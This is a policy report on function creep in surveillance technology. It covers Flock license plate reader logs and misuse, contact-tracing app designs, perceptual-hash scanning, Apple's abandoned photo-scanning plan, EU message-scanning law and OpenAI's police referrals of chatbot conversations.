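Flock gives each police department two audit logs a month. The Organization Audit lists searches by the department's staff, and the Network Audit lists searches of its cameras by outsiders. Both record who searched, when, for which plate and for what stated reason, along with any case number, but not what the search found.

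### Evidence that plate readers solve crimes

Flock says its cameras have helped police find hit-and-run drivers, murder suspects and kidnappers. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, notes that defenders cite studies suggesting that plate readers can reduce car thefts and help solve other crimes. For the other crimes, the article links to an account of seven solved cases. These cases show that the cameras can help, but not how often they do or how many of the cases police would have solved without them.

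Police disagree about the value of license plate readers. The sheriff in Jacksonville, Florida, called the technology "enormously valuable" while announcing that he would stop using it. The sheriff's office in Madison County, Georgia, ended its contract because it thought the costs outweighed the benefits. Both spoke during a public controversy, so neither statement is a neutral assessment.

The cameras can also help police arrest the wrong person. In October 2025 a speeding Dodge Durango killed three people on a Florida highway. Investigators searched Flock's network and found a black Durango nearby that belonged to Lindsey Isaacs, who spent 13 days in jail before a second team noticed that her car was undamaged. R Street Institute blames the investigators, not the camera, which had correctly recorded a car of the right type. This seems fair, but anyone counting solved cases should also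 count mistaken arrests.

Flock's logs can't settle the argument because they don't record the results of searches. To settle it, a department would have to follow a sample of searches to the end of each case and, ideally, compare its record with that of a similar department without cameras.

### Three ways into Washington's data

To find out whether immigration authorities were using local cameras, the University of Washington researchers sent public records requests in July 2025 to 48 police agencies in the state known to use Flock. They asked for both kinds of log and each agency's sharing settings, and received records from 35 jurisdictions. A state law, Keep Washington Working, bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement.

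They found access of three kinds, which they named after doors:

| Access | How it worked | Extent in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | The agency's settings shared its network directly with Border Patrol | At least 8 agencies |
| Back door | Border Patrol searched the network although the agency had not explicitly authorized it | At least 10 police departments |
| Side door | Police with legitimate access ran a search for immigration authorities | One local agency searched for "ICE"; agencies elsewhere ran thousands of similar searches |

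Front-door access is the simplest case because the local agency chose to allow it, though some officials may not have thought hard about the choice. Back-door access is harder to explain. Between May and August 2025, dozens of Border Patrol users ran thousands of searches that reached these ten departments' data, and UWCHR could not establish how. Flock might have let Border Patrol in, or the departments might have switched on "National Lookup", which a customer does by checking a single box. UWCHR could not tell from the records whether anyone had checked it.

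In the clearest side-door case, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks on May 23, 2025, and gave "ICE" as the reason. The researchers thought this almost certainly broke state law. Several other departments searched on behalf of Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency that traditionally pursued traffickers and terrorists but had moved most of its investigators to deportation work. Those searches are harder to judge because the agency still handles some ordinary crime.

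The study's table only partly supports its suggestion that restricting access to agencies within the state protected the three agencies whose logs contained no immigration searches. Five agencies with complete records listed no out-of-state organizations in their sharing reports. Border Patrol still searched the data of two of them, Prosser and Renton, and other police made immigration-related searches of data from a third, Lynnwood. Only Mount Vernon and Olympia had neither. The other agency without immigration searches, in Kittitas County, did share outside the state, and the researchers had only one month of its logs.

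The settings were also a poor guide to whose data Renton's police could search. Renton's report listed 91 organizations that shared data with its police, but its log recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks. The settings page alone was not enough to establish who could see Renton's cars and whose cars Renton could see.

These extensions added users and purposes to an existing database, in some cases through a checkbox. None of them required machine learning beyond what the cameras already used.

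### The search for a woman who had an abortion

On May 9, 2025, an officer at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's network nationwide for a woman who had given herself an abortion. The officer entered the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Texas bans almost all abortions, but the search included cameras in Yakima and Prosser, two cities in Washington, which protects access to abortion. 404 Media reported the search that month, and later reporting revealed that the authorities had considered charging the woman.

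Every officer involved may have had permission to use the system. The departments in Yakima and Prosser had bought cameras to deal with crime in their own towns, and Texas police used them to investigate something that is not a crime in Washington. A limit such as "law enforcement purposes only" would not have prevented this, because the two states' laws differ. Illinois tried to prevent such uses by making out-of-state police promise in writing not to use its data to enforce abortion or immigration laws.

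### Flock's reply and later changes

Flock's chief executive said in June 2025 that sharing data was "a local decision", not the company's. Two months later, reporters in Colorado found that Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency of Border Patrol, had searched the data of customers who never meant to share with federal authorities. Flock then disclosed a pilot program with the agency and admitted that it had "communicated poorly". The company also put federal users in a separate category and removed them from statewide and nationwide lookup.

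Flock Safety responded to the Washington study the day after its publication. Its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) complains that the researchers never contacted the company and insists that every customer has "complete control" over sharing. It does not explain how Border Patrol came to search the ten departments' data. It also dismisses worries about abortion and immigration as "slippery slope arguments", although searches related to both had already happened. Flock added that it knew of no credible case in which anyone had used its technology to prosecute a woman over reproductive healthcare. This is consistent with the published facts of the Texas case, which show only that charges were considered.

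Flock's most specific remedy was a keyword filter. Where state law forbids immigration or abortion searches, the filter checks searches for related terms and blocks prohibited searches from reaching that state's cameras. By late summer 2026, the company had also changed its terms of use to forbid stalking and harassment, and its chief executive had said it would cut the default storage period from 30 days to seven, as TechSpot (2026) reports.

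The shorter storage period is probably the most useful of these changes because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. A search can't retrieve a month of someone's travels if most departments delete their records after a week. But the period is only a default, so a department may be able to keep its records longer.

### What a typed reason proves

The keyword filter works only if officers enter the real reason for a search. An officer who wants to help ICE can write "investigation", which many officers already write for ordinary searches. Suppose a department's officers give "ICE" as the reason for ten searches in a month. If the filter blocks those ten, the officers might give up, or they might run the same searches under a vaguer reason. In the second case, the log would look cleaner, but supervisors would know less than before about why officers were searching.

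A case from Oklahoma shows that the reason an officer enters for a search can be unfounded. Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, looked up the past movements of a car with California plates. He typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, and the software did not check them. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), he had seen no violation and had no evidence that would justify an investigation.

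A case number is better evidence than a stated reason because a supervisor can open the file and see whether the search belongs there. Supervisors would need to check a fair number of searches to find misuse. If 1 percent of searches are improper, a random sample of 20 has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one improper search, and a sample of 200 has about an 87 percent chance.

This works for a department's own staff but not for outsiders. When a Texas deputy searches cameras in Prosser, the case file is in Texas, and the police in Prosser can't open it. Hutto, Texas, gave up its cameras partly because the outside agencies that could search its data were not bound by its police policies. The more widely a department shares its data, the more searches it logs but has no practical way to verify.

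### Logs nobody had opened

Some Washington agencies had never looked at their logs. Sedro-Woolley refused the researchers' request, saying it had not run the reports, so "no records exist". Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila also withheld their Network Audits, arguing that reports they had never reviewed were not public records. This argument may or may not hold up legally, but it reflects badly on the agencies' supervision, and accepting it would reward departments for not checking their logs.

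*Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), a set of letters from Berkeley's civilian oversight body, describes how outside agencies searched license plate data from nearby Mountain View, California, unnoticed while the search log went unread. Someone had switched on statewide lookup for 29 of Mountain View's 30 cameras, and more than 250 California agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorized searches over more than a year. A nationwide setting had also given federal agencies, including the Air Force, access. Police said Flock had enabled both settings without telling them. The chief turned off all the cameras on February 2, 2026, and the council ended the contract three weeks later.

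No supervisor could read 600,000 entries, but a list of the organizations that had searched the cameras would have fit on a few pages. A single unfamiliar name on that list should have prompted a phone call. The board blamed the delay on nobody reviewing the logs, and asked Berkeley to audit its own logs at least monthly.

The board was arguing against giving Flock more business, so its letter is not a neutral account. The episode is still evidence against Flock's claim that customers have complete control. It also makes the first explanation of Washington's back door somewhat more plausible, though it doesn't prove that the same thing happened there.

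### Logs that outsiders read

Most of this is known only because of the same logs. 404 Media found the searches for ICE because officers had typed "ICE" or "illegal immigration" into the reason field, and the abortion search was found in much the same way. The Washington study used both kinds of log and the agencies' sharing reports. Berkeley's police found searches marked "ICE" and "CBP" when they audited their own data in July 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used logs to document searches connected with political demonstrations.

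The audit log restrained the system mainly after its contents were published, which is not how Flock describes it working. Supervisors rarely stopped a search, but journalists and researchers obtained the logs months later, and what they published led to new settings, lawsuits and canceled contracts. This did not help the woman in Texas, because the search was over before anyone outside the police knew of it.

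Exposure of this kind also depends partly on officers giving honest reasons for their searches. Border Patrol's own searches appear in the logs under its name, but the researchers could recognize a side-door search only if the stated reason revealed it. Their figures for those searches are therefore a minimum, and officers who know about the news coverage have a motive to give vaguer reasons in future. Exposure also depends on public records laws. If the cities that withheld their logs are right about the law, other departments could keep theirs secret just by not opening them.

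### State laws and the people who enforce them

Washington had no statute on plate readers when the study appeared, but several states did, including California, Virginia and Illinois. California forbids its police from sharing plate data with any agency outside the state. Virginia limits searches to certain criminal investigations. UWCHR cites research suggesting that police regularly violate the three states' laws.

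State officials have enforced some limits on sharing license plate reader data. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State concluded in August 2025 that Flock, which supplies the readers, had broken state law by letting Customs and Border Protection reach Illinois data through National Lookup. In October 2025 California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon over what the board describes as systematic illegal sharing with federal agencies. Holding both suppliers and cities responsible seems necessary, because a city can share data unlawfully on purpose and a supplier can open a network without the city noticing.

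A ban on sharing with other states is also much easier to enforce than a rule about purposes. An auditor can see from the log that a searcher works for Border Patrol, whatever reason the searcher typed. But neither state can easily catch a local officer who runs a permitted search and reads the result to a federal agent over the phone.

Contracts can also set limits. Braga (2026), in *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*, reports that in Connecticut Flock is not allowed to share plate data for immigration enforcement. Customers can sue if Flock breaks such a term, but it restrains the company more than the police.

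### Warrants as a stronger check

Critics would prefer that police get a warrant before they search. Officers now only have to type a reason into a field, whereas a judge would read that reason in advance and demand evidence for it. Whether the Constitution requires a warrant depends on whether looking up a car's past movements is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

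In the Oklahoma case, *United States v. Kyle*, the federal judge Sara Hill ruled at the start of October 2026 that it is. Flock's cameras had recorded Melissa Kyle's car more than 50 times in a month, which let the deputy trace her from Missouri toward the California border and back. Hill relied on Supreme Court decisions about phone location records and called compiling such histories "indiscriminate mass surveillance". Her ruling protects every driver against idle searches, but it also excluded the evidence in this case, including 91 pounds of methamphetamine found in Kyle's car.

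Flock Safety replies in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* that drivers have little privacy to lose on a public road, because anyone can watch a car there. It also points out that a hot-list alert marks one sighting and does not follow the car. This is a reasonable defense of a single alert, but it is less convincing for 50 sightings joined together, which no bystander could have collected.

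Most courts have so far sided with Flock. The day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's cameras under the state constitution, and Reason describes such lawsuits as almost uniformly unsuccessful. Tokson is more hopeful and reads recent decisions as a sign that warrantless use is unconstitutional. In an earlier ruling, *United States of America v. Lawrence Sturdivant*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio allowed a warrantless search in an investigation of ten robberies but called the question "close and difficult". That case is now before a federal appeals court, where the ACLU of Ohio (2026) and two other groups filed a brief in November. Until higher courts decide, a driver's protection depends largely on which judge hears the case.

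### Cities that canceled

Many local governments have acted without waiting for the courts. The three available counts of these actions differ considerably, mainly because they measure different things. One comes from the Institute for Justice's database (2026). Another comes from the *Flock Termination Tracker*, a community-maintained list from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in California.

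| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Justice | Local governments that canceled or did not renew any plate reader contract since the start of 2025, without pauses or changes of supplier | 284 by October 22, 2026 |
| Secure Justice | Cities and counties that dropped Flock since 2021, from a list that also includes pauses | 214 by about the end of August 2026 |
| Tokson | Cities that canceled or declined to renew | More than 80, in November 2026 |

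The highest count also uses the strictest definition and links to a source for each entry, so it is probably the best of the three, although it includes Newburgh, New York, twice. The pace of departures has risen. Secure Justice recorded 90 in August 2026, four times as many as in July.

Not all 284 decisions were about function creep. Rowan County, North Carolina, wanted to spend the money on something else, and Itasca County, Minnesota, called the cameras "easy money to cut". Hewitt, Texas, had lost its state funding. Maries County, Missouri, canceled after Flock's representatives missed a meeting. Several of those that cited privacy were reacting to abuse elsewhere in the country and did not claim to have found any locally. Their votes are good evidence that the public has lost trust in the network, but weaker evidence of how often police misuse it.

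A Flock spokesperson told TechSpot that new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, but the company did not give the number of new customers. The ratio may also exclude early terminations, which made up 21 of the 30 cancellations that the Institute for Justice lists for October. Still, Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its system, so even 284 departures would be under 6 percent of them, and the network could keep growing despite a record number of cities leaving.

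Some customers have found it hard to leave Flock. The agreement that the company offered Berkeley in March 2026 had no clause letting the city exit at will. The city would have had to prove a serious breach and then give Flock 30 days to fix it. The agreement also let Flock upgrade the platform without the city's consent and generally capped its liability at a year's fees, or roughly $65,000 to $80,000 for each program. Reason reports that when a community college in Illinois tried to cancel and tied garbage bags over its cameras, Flock's technicians cut the bags off. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) describes police departments unplugging or removing cameras themselves because the company has ignored their requests. Even after a council votes to end a contract, the surveillance may continue until someone physically disconnects the cameras.

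### Texas and Florida

State governments can act on a larger scale. On August 28, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (Alajaji and Schwartz, 2026) notes that the order came just as the Texas Tribune was preparing to report that a state agency had put at least $30 million into the network. Three days later, Florida's transportation department revoked every permit for plate readers alongside state highways and gave agencies 30 days to remove the devices. Its memo cited a rapid increase in cameras and "concerning reports of misuse".

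Neither measure is a ban. Texas cities may still pay for cameras themselves. The Florida memo does not mention cameras on private land or those that local police own (Constantin, 2026, *Florida and Texas both moved against Flock cameras in a single week*). But the measures reduced the use of plate readers more than their wording required. Jacksonville's sheriff stopped using them throughout the county, Plano disabled its cameras after the Texas order, and two Florida cities ended their contracts because of the highway rule. Controls on money and roadside permits were effective, perhaps because officials could apply them without working out why anyone had searched for a particular car.

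They are also easy to reverse. A governor who freezes funding can later release it, and the cameras will still be for sale. A federal ban might last longer, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill for one, according to TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional*.

### Cameras beyond the council's control

A local vote covers only local cameras. The city of Newburgh canceled its contract, but the neighboring town of Newburgh kept its cameras, so city residents who drive there still end up in the database. Private owners can also keep their cameras. But each departure makes the network a little less useful to everyone else, which the mayor of Richmond, Virginia, gave as a reason for not renewing the city's contract.

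El Paso, Texas, went further than most in September 2026, when its council shut down 150 cameras and prohibited officials from installing new ones without its approval. The approval requirement prevents police from quietly switching suppliers, but it wouldn't stop them from using someone else's cameras.

New Orleans had that problem with face recognition. A 2022 ordinance let police use it to identify particular suspects in violent crimes, but not for general surveillance. Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, ran its own camera network, compared passing faces with a watchlist, and sent alerts about matches to officers' phones. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that this had been going on for about two years, and that police had left the resulting cases out of their required reports to the city council on face recognition. The police superintendent had paused the automatic alerts in April.

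The council had debated the technology, limited what it could be used for and required regular reports, which is much of what critics of Flock ask for. But the cameras did not belong to the city, and the council learned only what police chose to tell it. If the ordinance had barred police from acting on any alert that Project NOLA had not also sent to the council's own auditor, officers would have found it harder to keep the practice out of the record.

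## Can design confine message scanning and contact tracing to one use?

The New Orleans council could limit how its police used face recognition, but not what a private camera network recorded. The engineers who built contact-tracing apps in 2020 could decide what a phone would record and who could read it before anyone installed an app. Singapore's government and a partnership of Apple and Google made opposite choices.

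### TraceTogether and the government's key

Singapore launched its app, TraceTogether, in March 2020 and later added a small token for people without a suitable phone. Neither needed machine learning. The system worked in four steps:

1. A user registered with the government, whose server gave the phone a supply of temporary codes. Each code was an encrypted version of the user's identity.
2. Phones that came near each other exchanged codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and stored them.
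3. Each phone deleted the codes it had collected after 25 days.
4. A user who tested positive uploaded the stored codes. The health authorities decrypted them and called the people they belonged to.

This design protected privacy in some ways. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, stressed that the app recorded no locations and kept its data on the user's device. But the government held the key that could identify people from their codes. NLnet's *NGIReviewFacility Deliverable 3.1 HighLevelAssessment BlueTrace*, an outside review of the underlying protocol, warned that an authority with such a key could link a whistleblower to a journalist or track opposition groups. The authority could do this cheaply, without a warrant and after the fact.

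Singapore's ministers had promised that only contact tracers would use TraceTogether data. Several gave "blanket assurances" from at least mid-2020, according to a speech by the opposition Workers' Party (2021). But on January 4, 2021, Tan, a junior minister, told parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let police obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). A day later, ministers admitted that police had already used the data in a murder case, according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*. Balakrishnan told parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

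If that is true, nobody planned this extension. The legal code already let police order anyone to hand over a phone, and phones now contained a record of whom their owners had met. Police could not use the codes in that record without the government's key, so the government could have kept its promise by refusing to decrypt them, but no rule required it to refuse.

The government apologized and wrote such a rule within a month. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's digital ministry, describes a law that let police use the data only for seven categories of serious offense, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The law overrode every other statute, made misuse punishable by up to two years in prison, and required agencies to delete the data after the pandemic. It broke the original promise but left police with less power than in January,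 when they could demand the data for any crime.

Police seem to have followed the law. Shanmugam reported in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May 2020. The government later shut the system down. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), it had deleted the personal tracing data by February 1, 2024, except for data from the murder case, which police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence. This evidence comes from the government, so it would not show any undisclosed requests.

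Users did not leave in large numbers. Participation rose from 78 percent when Balakrishnan spoke to over 80 percent by February. That is weak evidence that people didn't mind police access, because the government was also planning to require the app or token at many public places. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, noted that police could also access data from a tracing device made for migrant workers, who would be disproportionately affected.

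### What Apple and Google kept from health authorities

Apple and Google released their exposure notification system in May 2020 for health authorities to build into their own apps. It also relied on Bluetooth codes, but the phone created them:

1. Each phone generated a random key every day and used it to produce codes that changed every 10 to 20 minutes. The user did not have to give a name or number.
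2. Nearby phones stored the codes for about two weeks.
3. A user who tested positive could upload their own daily keys.
4. Every phone regularly downloaded the uploaded keys, recreated the codes from them, and looked for those codes in its own log. If it found enough contact, it warned its owner.

The main difference is in the third step. In Singapore, an infected person uploaded the codes of everyone they had met, whereas here they uploaded only their own keys.

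| | TraceTogether | Exposure notification |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the codes | Government server | The user's phone |
| What an infected person uploaded | Other people's codes | Their own keys |
| What the health authority learned | Who the contacts were and how to call them | That someone had uploaded keys |
| What police could learn from one phone | Its owner's contacts, with the government's key | Random codes with no names |

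The system closely resembled DP-3T, an academic design from the same spring. Nobody could draw up a list of a suspect's contacts from such a system, because no such list existed. About Manchester, a local news site, slightly overstated the protection when it reported that because DP-3T kept data on the phone, it was "not able to be repurposed for anything other than public health". Someone who recorded the codes passing a particular doorway could later recognize those of an infected person, and police with two unlocked phones might be able to work out whether their owners had been near each other.

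The tradeoff was that health authorities could not call people who had been exposed, check whether they were isolating, or see where an outbreak had begun. Singapore's contact tracers could do much of this, and MDDI credited TraceTogether and other digital tools with cutting the average tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half.

The private design still prevented many infections. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the app prevented about 284,000 cases by one method and 594,000 by another during its first three months in England and Wales. These results do not show which design was better, because Singapore measured speed and the British study estimated cases prevented.

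Another drawback was that Apple and Google made decisions for elected governments. Britain first tested its own centralized app, but it detected only about 4 percent of nearby iPhones because Apple restricted what ordinary apps could do with Bluetooth in the background. The government switched to the Apple and Google system in June 2020. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update that would have asked infected users to upload a list of places they had visited, because their terms prohibited it. People who distrust governments may welcome that, but it is hard to defend as democratic when a health service wanted the change for health reasons.

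Some designs fell between the two. Hoepman (2021), in *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus*, proposed two centralized protocols that do not let anyone reconstruct a device's past locations. This would remove one kind of misuse, but an authority that can reach an infected person's contacts still has information that police might want.

### Fingerprints that do not describe the picture

Companies try to confine software that scans messages and uploads by limiting what it looks for. They can't withhold the data, because the software has to examine the content.

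An ordinary hash, the short fingerprint of a file, changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. A perceptual hash is designed to stay nearly the same after such changes. A simple version shrinks a picture to a grid of eight by eight gray squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. Compressing or slightly brightening the picture changes only a few of the 64 digits, so the software might count two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in ten places or fewer.

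The chance that two random strings of 64 digits are this similar is about one in 100 million. If the list contains a million hashes, an innocent picture has about a 1 percent chance of matching at least one of them. These are not the error rates of real systems, which use more elaborate hashes on pictures that aren't random. But a longer list produces more false matches, as a larger face recognition gallery does, even if every addition is justified.

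As with any hash, the 64 digits don't indicate what the picture showed, so an engineer cannot restrict the software to pictures of abuse. Outsiders can't easily check the list either, because they would need the original pictures, which are illegal to possess in most countries.

### From child abuse images to terrorist videos

In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, the best-known perceptual hash. Microsoft donated it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse. Companies use it to compare uploads with pictures that trained staff have confirmed as abuse. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it but does not require them to look for it.

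In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. They argued that propaganda removed from one platform often reappeared on another, and that sharing hashes would help each company find it without exchanging the videos or any user data. They said they would begin with the most extreme material. The next year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the database.

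GIFCT at first limited the database mainly to material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. Most of those groups are Islamist, so the database left out much far-right violence. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, GIFCT began adding footage of such attacks even if the attacker belonged to no listed group. In 2021 it decided to include attackers' manifestos, terrorist publications and web links. Each addition had a respectable reason. GIFCT added the Christchurch footage partly out of fairness, because relying on the UN list had meant treating similar violence differently.

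Oversight did not grow as much. GIFCT became an independent organization with an advisory committee of officials, academics and civil society groups, and it publishes the number of hashes in each category. But technology companies still control its board, and outsiders cannot routinely compare the hashes with the original material. Each company also decides for itself what to do about a match.

A match is also less informative for terrorist content than for child abuse images. A picture of child abuse is illegal almost wherever it appears, but a journalist, a historian or a war crimes investigator may have good reason to post a terrorist video. In GIFCT's early figures, most hashes were in the category "glorification of terrorist acts", where context matters a great deal but isn't recorded in the hash.

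Some extensions of hashing are easier to defend. StopNCII, a British service launched in 2021, lets adults create hashes of their own intimate pictures so that participating platforms can block them. The pictures never leave the person's device, and the person who would be harmed if they were published decides which hashes go on the list.

### Apple's plan to search photos on the phone

Apple's plan of August 2021 was probably the most careful attempt to confine scanning to one purpose. Most companies that search for abuse images do so on their own servers. Apple wanted the user's phone to check each photo just before uploading it to iCloud, the company's online storage:

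1. A neural network called NeuralHash would compute a perceptual hash of the photo.
2. The phone would compare it with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images, without revealing the result to the user.
3. The phone would attach the encrypted result to the upload.
4. Apple would be able to decrypt the matching results only after an account had about 30 of them, because each match contained one piece of the key.
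5. An Apple employee would then look at small copies of the matching pictures and, if they showed abuse, report the user to NCMEC.

Apple said it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. It had tested the software on 100 million ordinary pictures and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. Even then, someone with a million photos would have about one false match on average, and would be extremely unlikely to have the 30 needed to flag an account. The calculation assumes errors are independent, which may not be true for someone with 50 nearly identical photos.

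The threshold protects people from accidental matches but not from changes to the list. If a government added 100 pictures that circulate among supporters of a banned movement, many supporters would exceed the threshold without any software error.

As further safeguards, Apple would use only hashes supplied by at least two child protection organizations under different governments. Every iPhone in the world would have the same list, and Apple would publish a fingerprint of the list so that people could check this. Its employees would report only pictures that showed abuse. Apple also said it would refuse any government demand to add other material to the list.

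Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), a group of 14 security researchers, argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* that these measures were not enough. A server can scan only what people send it, but software on a phone could reach everything stored there. Apple chose to scan only photos on their way to iCloud, and it could later reverse that choice. Two governments could agree to add the same pictures without users noticing. Users could confirm from the published fingerprint that everyone had the same list, but not that the list contained only abuse images.

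Apple had already replied to similar criticism in August. It pointed out that researchers can inspect software on a phone, while nobody outside a company can see what it does on its servers. That is a fair criticism of the companies that scan their servers today. Apple also promised to refuse if governments pressured it, but it has to obey the law in every country where it sells phones.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for stored photos, which allows only users' own devices to decrypt them. In a 2023 letter to a child safety group, Apple wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", which is largely what its critics had said. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering the new encryption to British users after the British government reportedly ordered it to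 provide access to stored data. The order did not concern a list of hashes, but it suggests the critics were right to expect government pressure.

Abandoning the plan may have left some abuse undiscovered. Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023, while Google made about 1.5 million. That gap is too large to ignore, but it doesn't measure how many children the plan would have helped, because the companies' services differ and many reports concern copies of the same pictures.

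### Europe's temporary permission

An EU directive has protected the confidentiality of messaging services since December 2020, so companies need legal permission to scan private messages. In 2021 lawmakers created a temporary exception for companies looking for child sexual abuse. The exception was written to expire on a set date, which lawmakers extended once, to April 3, 2026.

The permission then expired under the clause because Parliament and the governments could not agree on another extension. In March, Parliament had rejected automated checks of previously unknown material by a single vote, according to the campaigner Patrick Breyer, quoted in a later update to *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025).

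The permission returned less than four months later, even though most members who voted on July 9 opposed it again. At that stage of the procedure, the proposal would pass unless at least 360 members voted against it, and the opponents fell short, according to B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026) records that the governments approved the final text on July 23, with only Hungary against and Belgium abstaining. Opponents needed an unusually large majority to stop this renewal, whereas France's Olympic camera law had required supporters to find a majority for any renewal.

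Supporters thought the gap was dangerous. The EPP Group, the largest party group in Parliament, said that companies had missed as many as 55,000 reports of child abuse a day. That figure looks too high for Europe alone, since NCMEC received about 20.5 million reports worldwide in 2024, or roughly 56,000 a day. The group makes a stronger argument when it says that up to 99 percent of reports have come from companies' voluntary searches.

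The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) now allows scanning until April 3, 2028, for the "sole purpose" of detecting, reporting and removing child sexual abuse. Companies must:

- consult a data protection authority about the technology they use
- have a person confirm new material or suspected grooming (an adult's attempt to solicit a child) before reporting it
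- delete data about suspected abuse within 12 months
- publish their error rates every year

The regulation does not require this human confirmation for a match with a known image. It excludes audio and any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter most for function creep because they also rule out scanning a message on the sender's phone just before it is encrypted. France complained that the wording was "very broad".

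### The proposed permanent law

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would have let authorities order companies to scan even encrypted messages. The governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position in November 2025, and negotiators provisionally agreed in 2026 to exclude encrypted messages. They still disagree about who may be searched and for what.

Parliament wants companies to search only specific suspects' accounts, with a judge's approval and for known images. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable summarized in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026).

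Known images, new images and grooming each require different technology to detect. Hash matching finds known images, and its list is limited to specific pictures that someone has confirmed as abuse. To find new images, a company needs a classifier, a machine learning model that estimates whether a picture nobody has reviewed shows abuse. To find grooming, it has to analyze conversations.

Classifiers are improving. In November 2026 OpenAI released one that scores unfamiliar images to guide human reviewers. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that in early tests it flagged 48 percent fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to show abuse. The article does not give the share of flagged images that showed abuse before, but if it was only 10 percent, about 80 percent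 of the flags would still be wrong.

The agreement on encryption has become less certain. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The proposal came from Ireland, which is chairing the governments' side of the talks. The German Bar Association warned that the change could allow scanning on users' devices. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

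The governments' ambassadors discussed the matter on December 2, and negotiators were due to meet again on December 8. The governments had also considered going around Parliament's negotiators, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). As of December 5, 2026, there was no permanent law. If the talks fail, the temporary rules remain in force until 2028.

### Chatbot conversations and the police

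AI companies have begun to send information that people typed into a chatbot to the police. These companies usually store conversations in a form they can read, and they monitor the conversations to enforce their own rules. Sharing conversations with police adds a new user of that monitoring and a new action that can follow from it.

OpenAI described its message scanning in August 2025, in a blog post mostly about helping users in emotional distress. Software picks out conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others, and a small team reviews them. OpenAI said it might contact police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It said it would respect the privacy of people at risk of harming only themselves by not referring them to police.

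OpenAI loosened this standard after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had banned the suspect's account the previous year but decided that the conversations did not justify a referral. After the shooting, it told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible, so that reviewers could refer someone who had not mentioned a target, a method or a time. The change is understandable, but the new standard will also cover more people who are angry, writing fiction or talking about a frightening thought they would never act on.

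OpenAI made over 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026. It gave no breakdown of them (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The number is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. Without a breakdown or an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria affected the number of referrals, or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

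OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027. They would be most useful if they included the number of conversations that staff read, the reasons for each referral and what police found.

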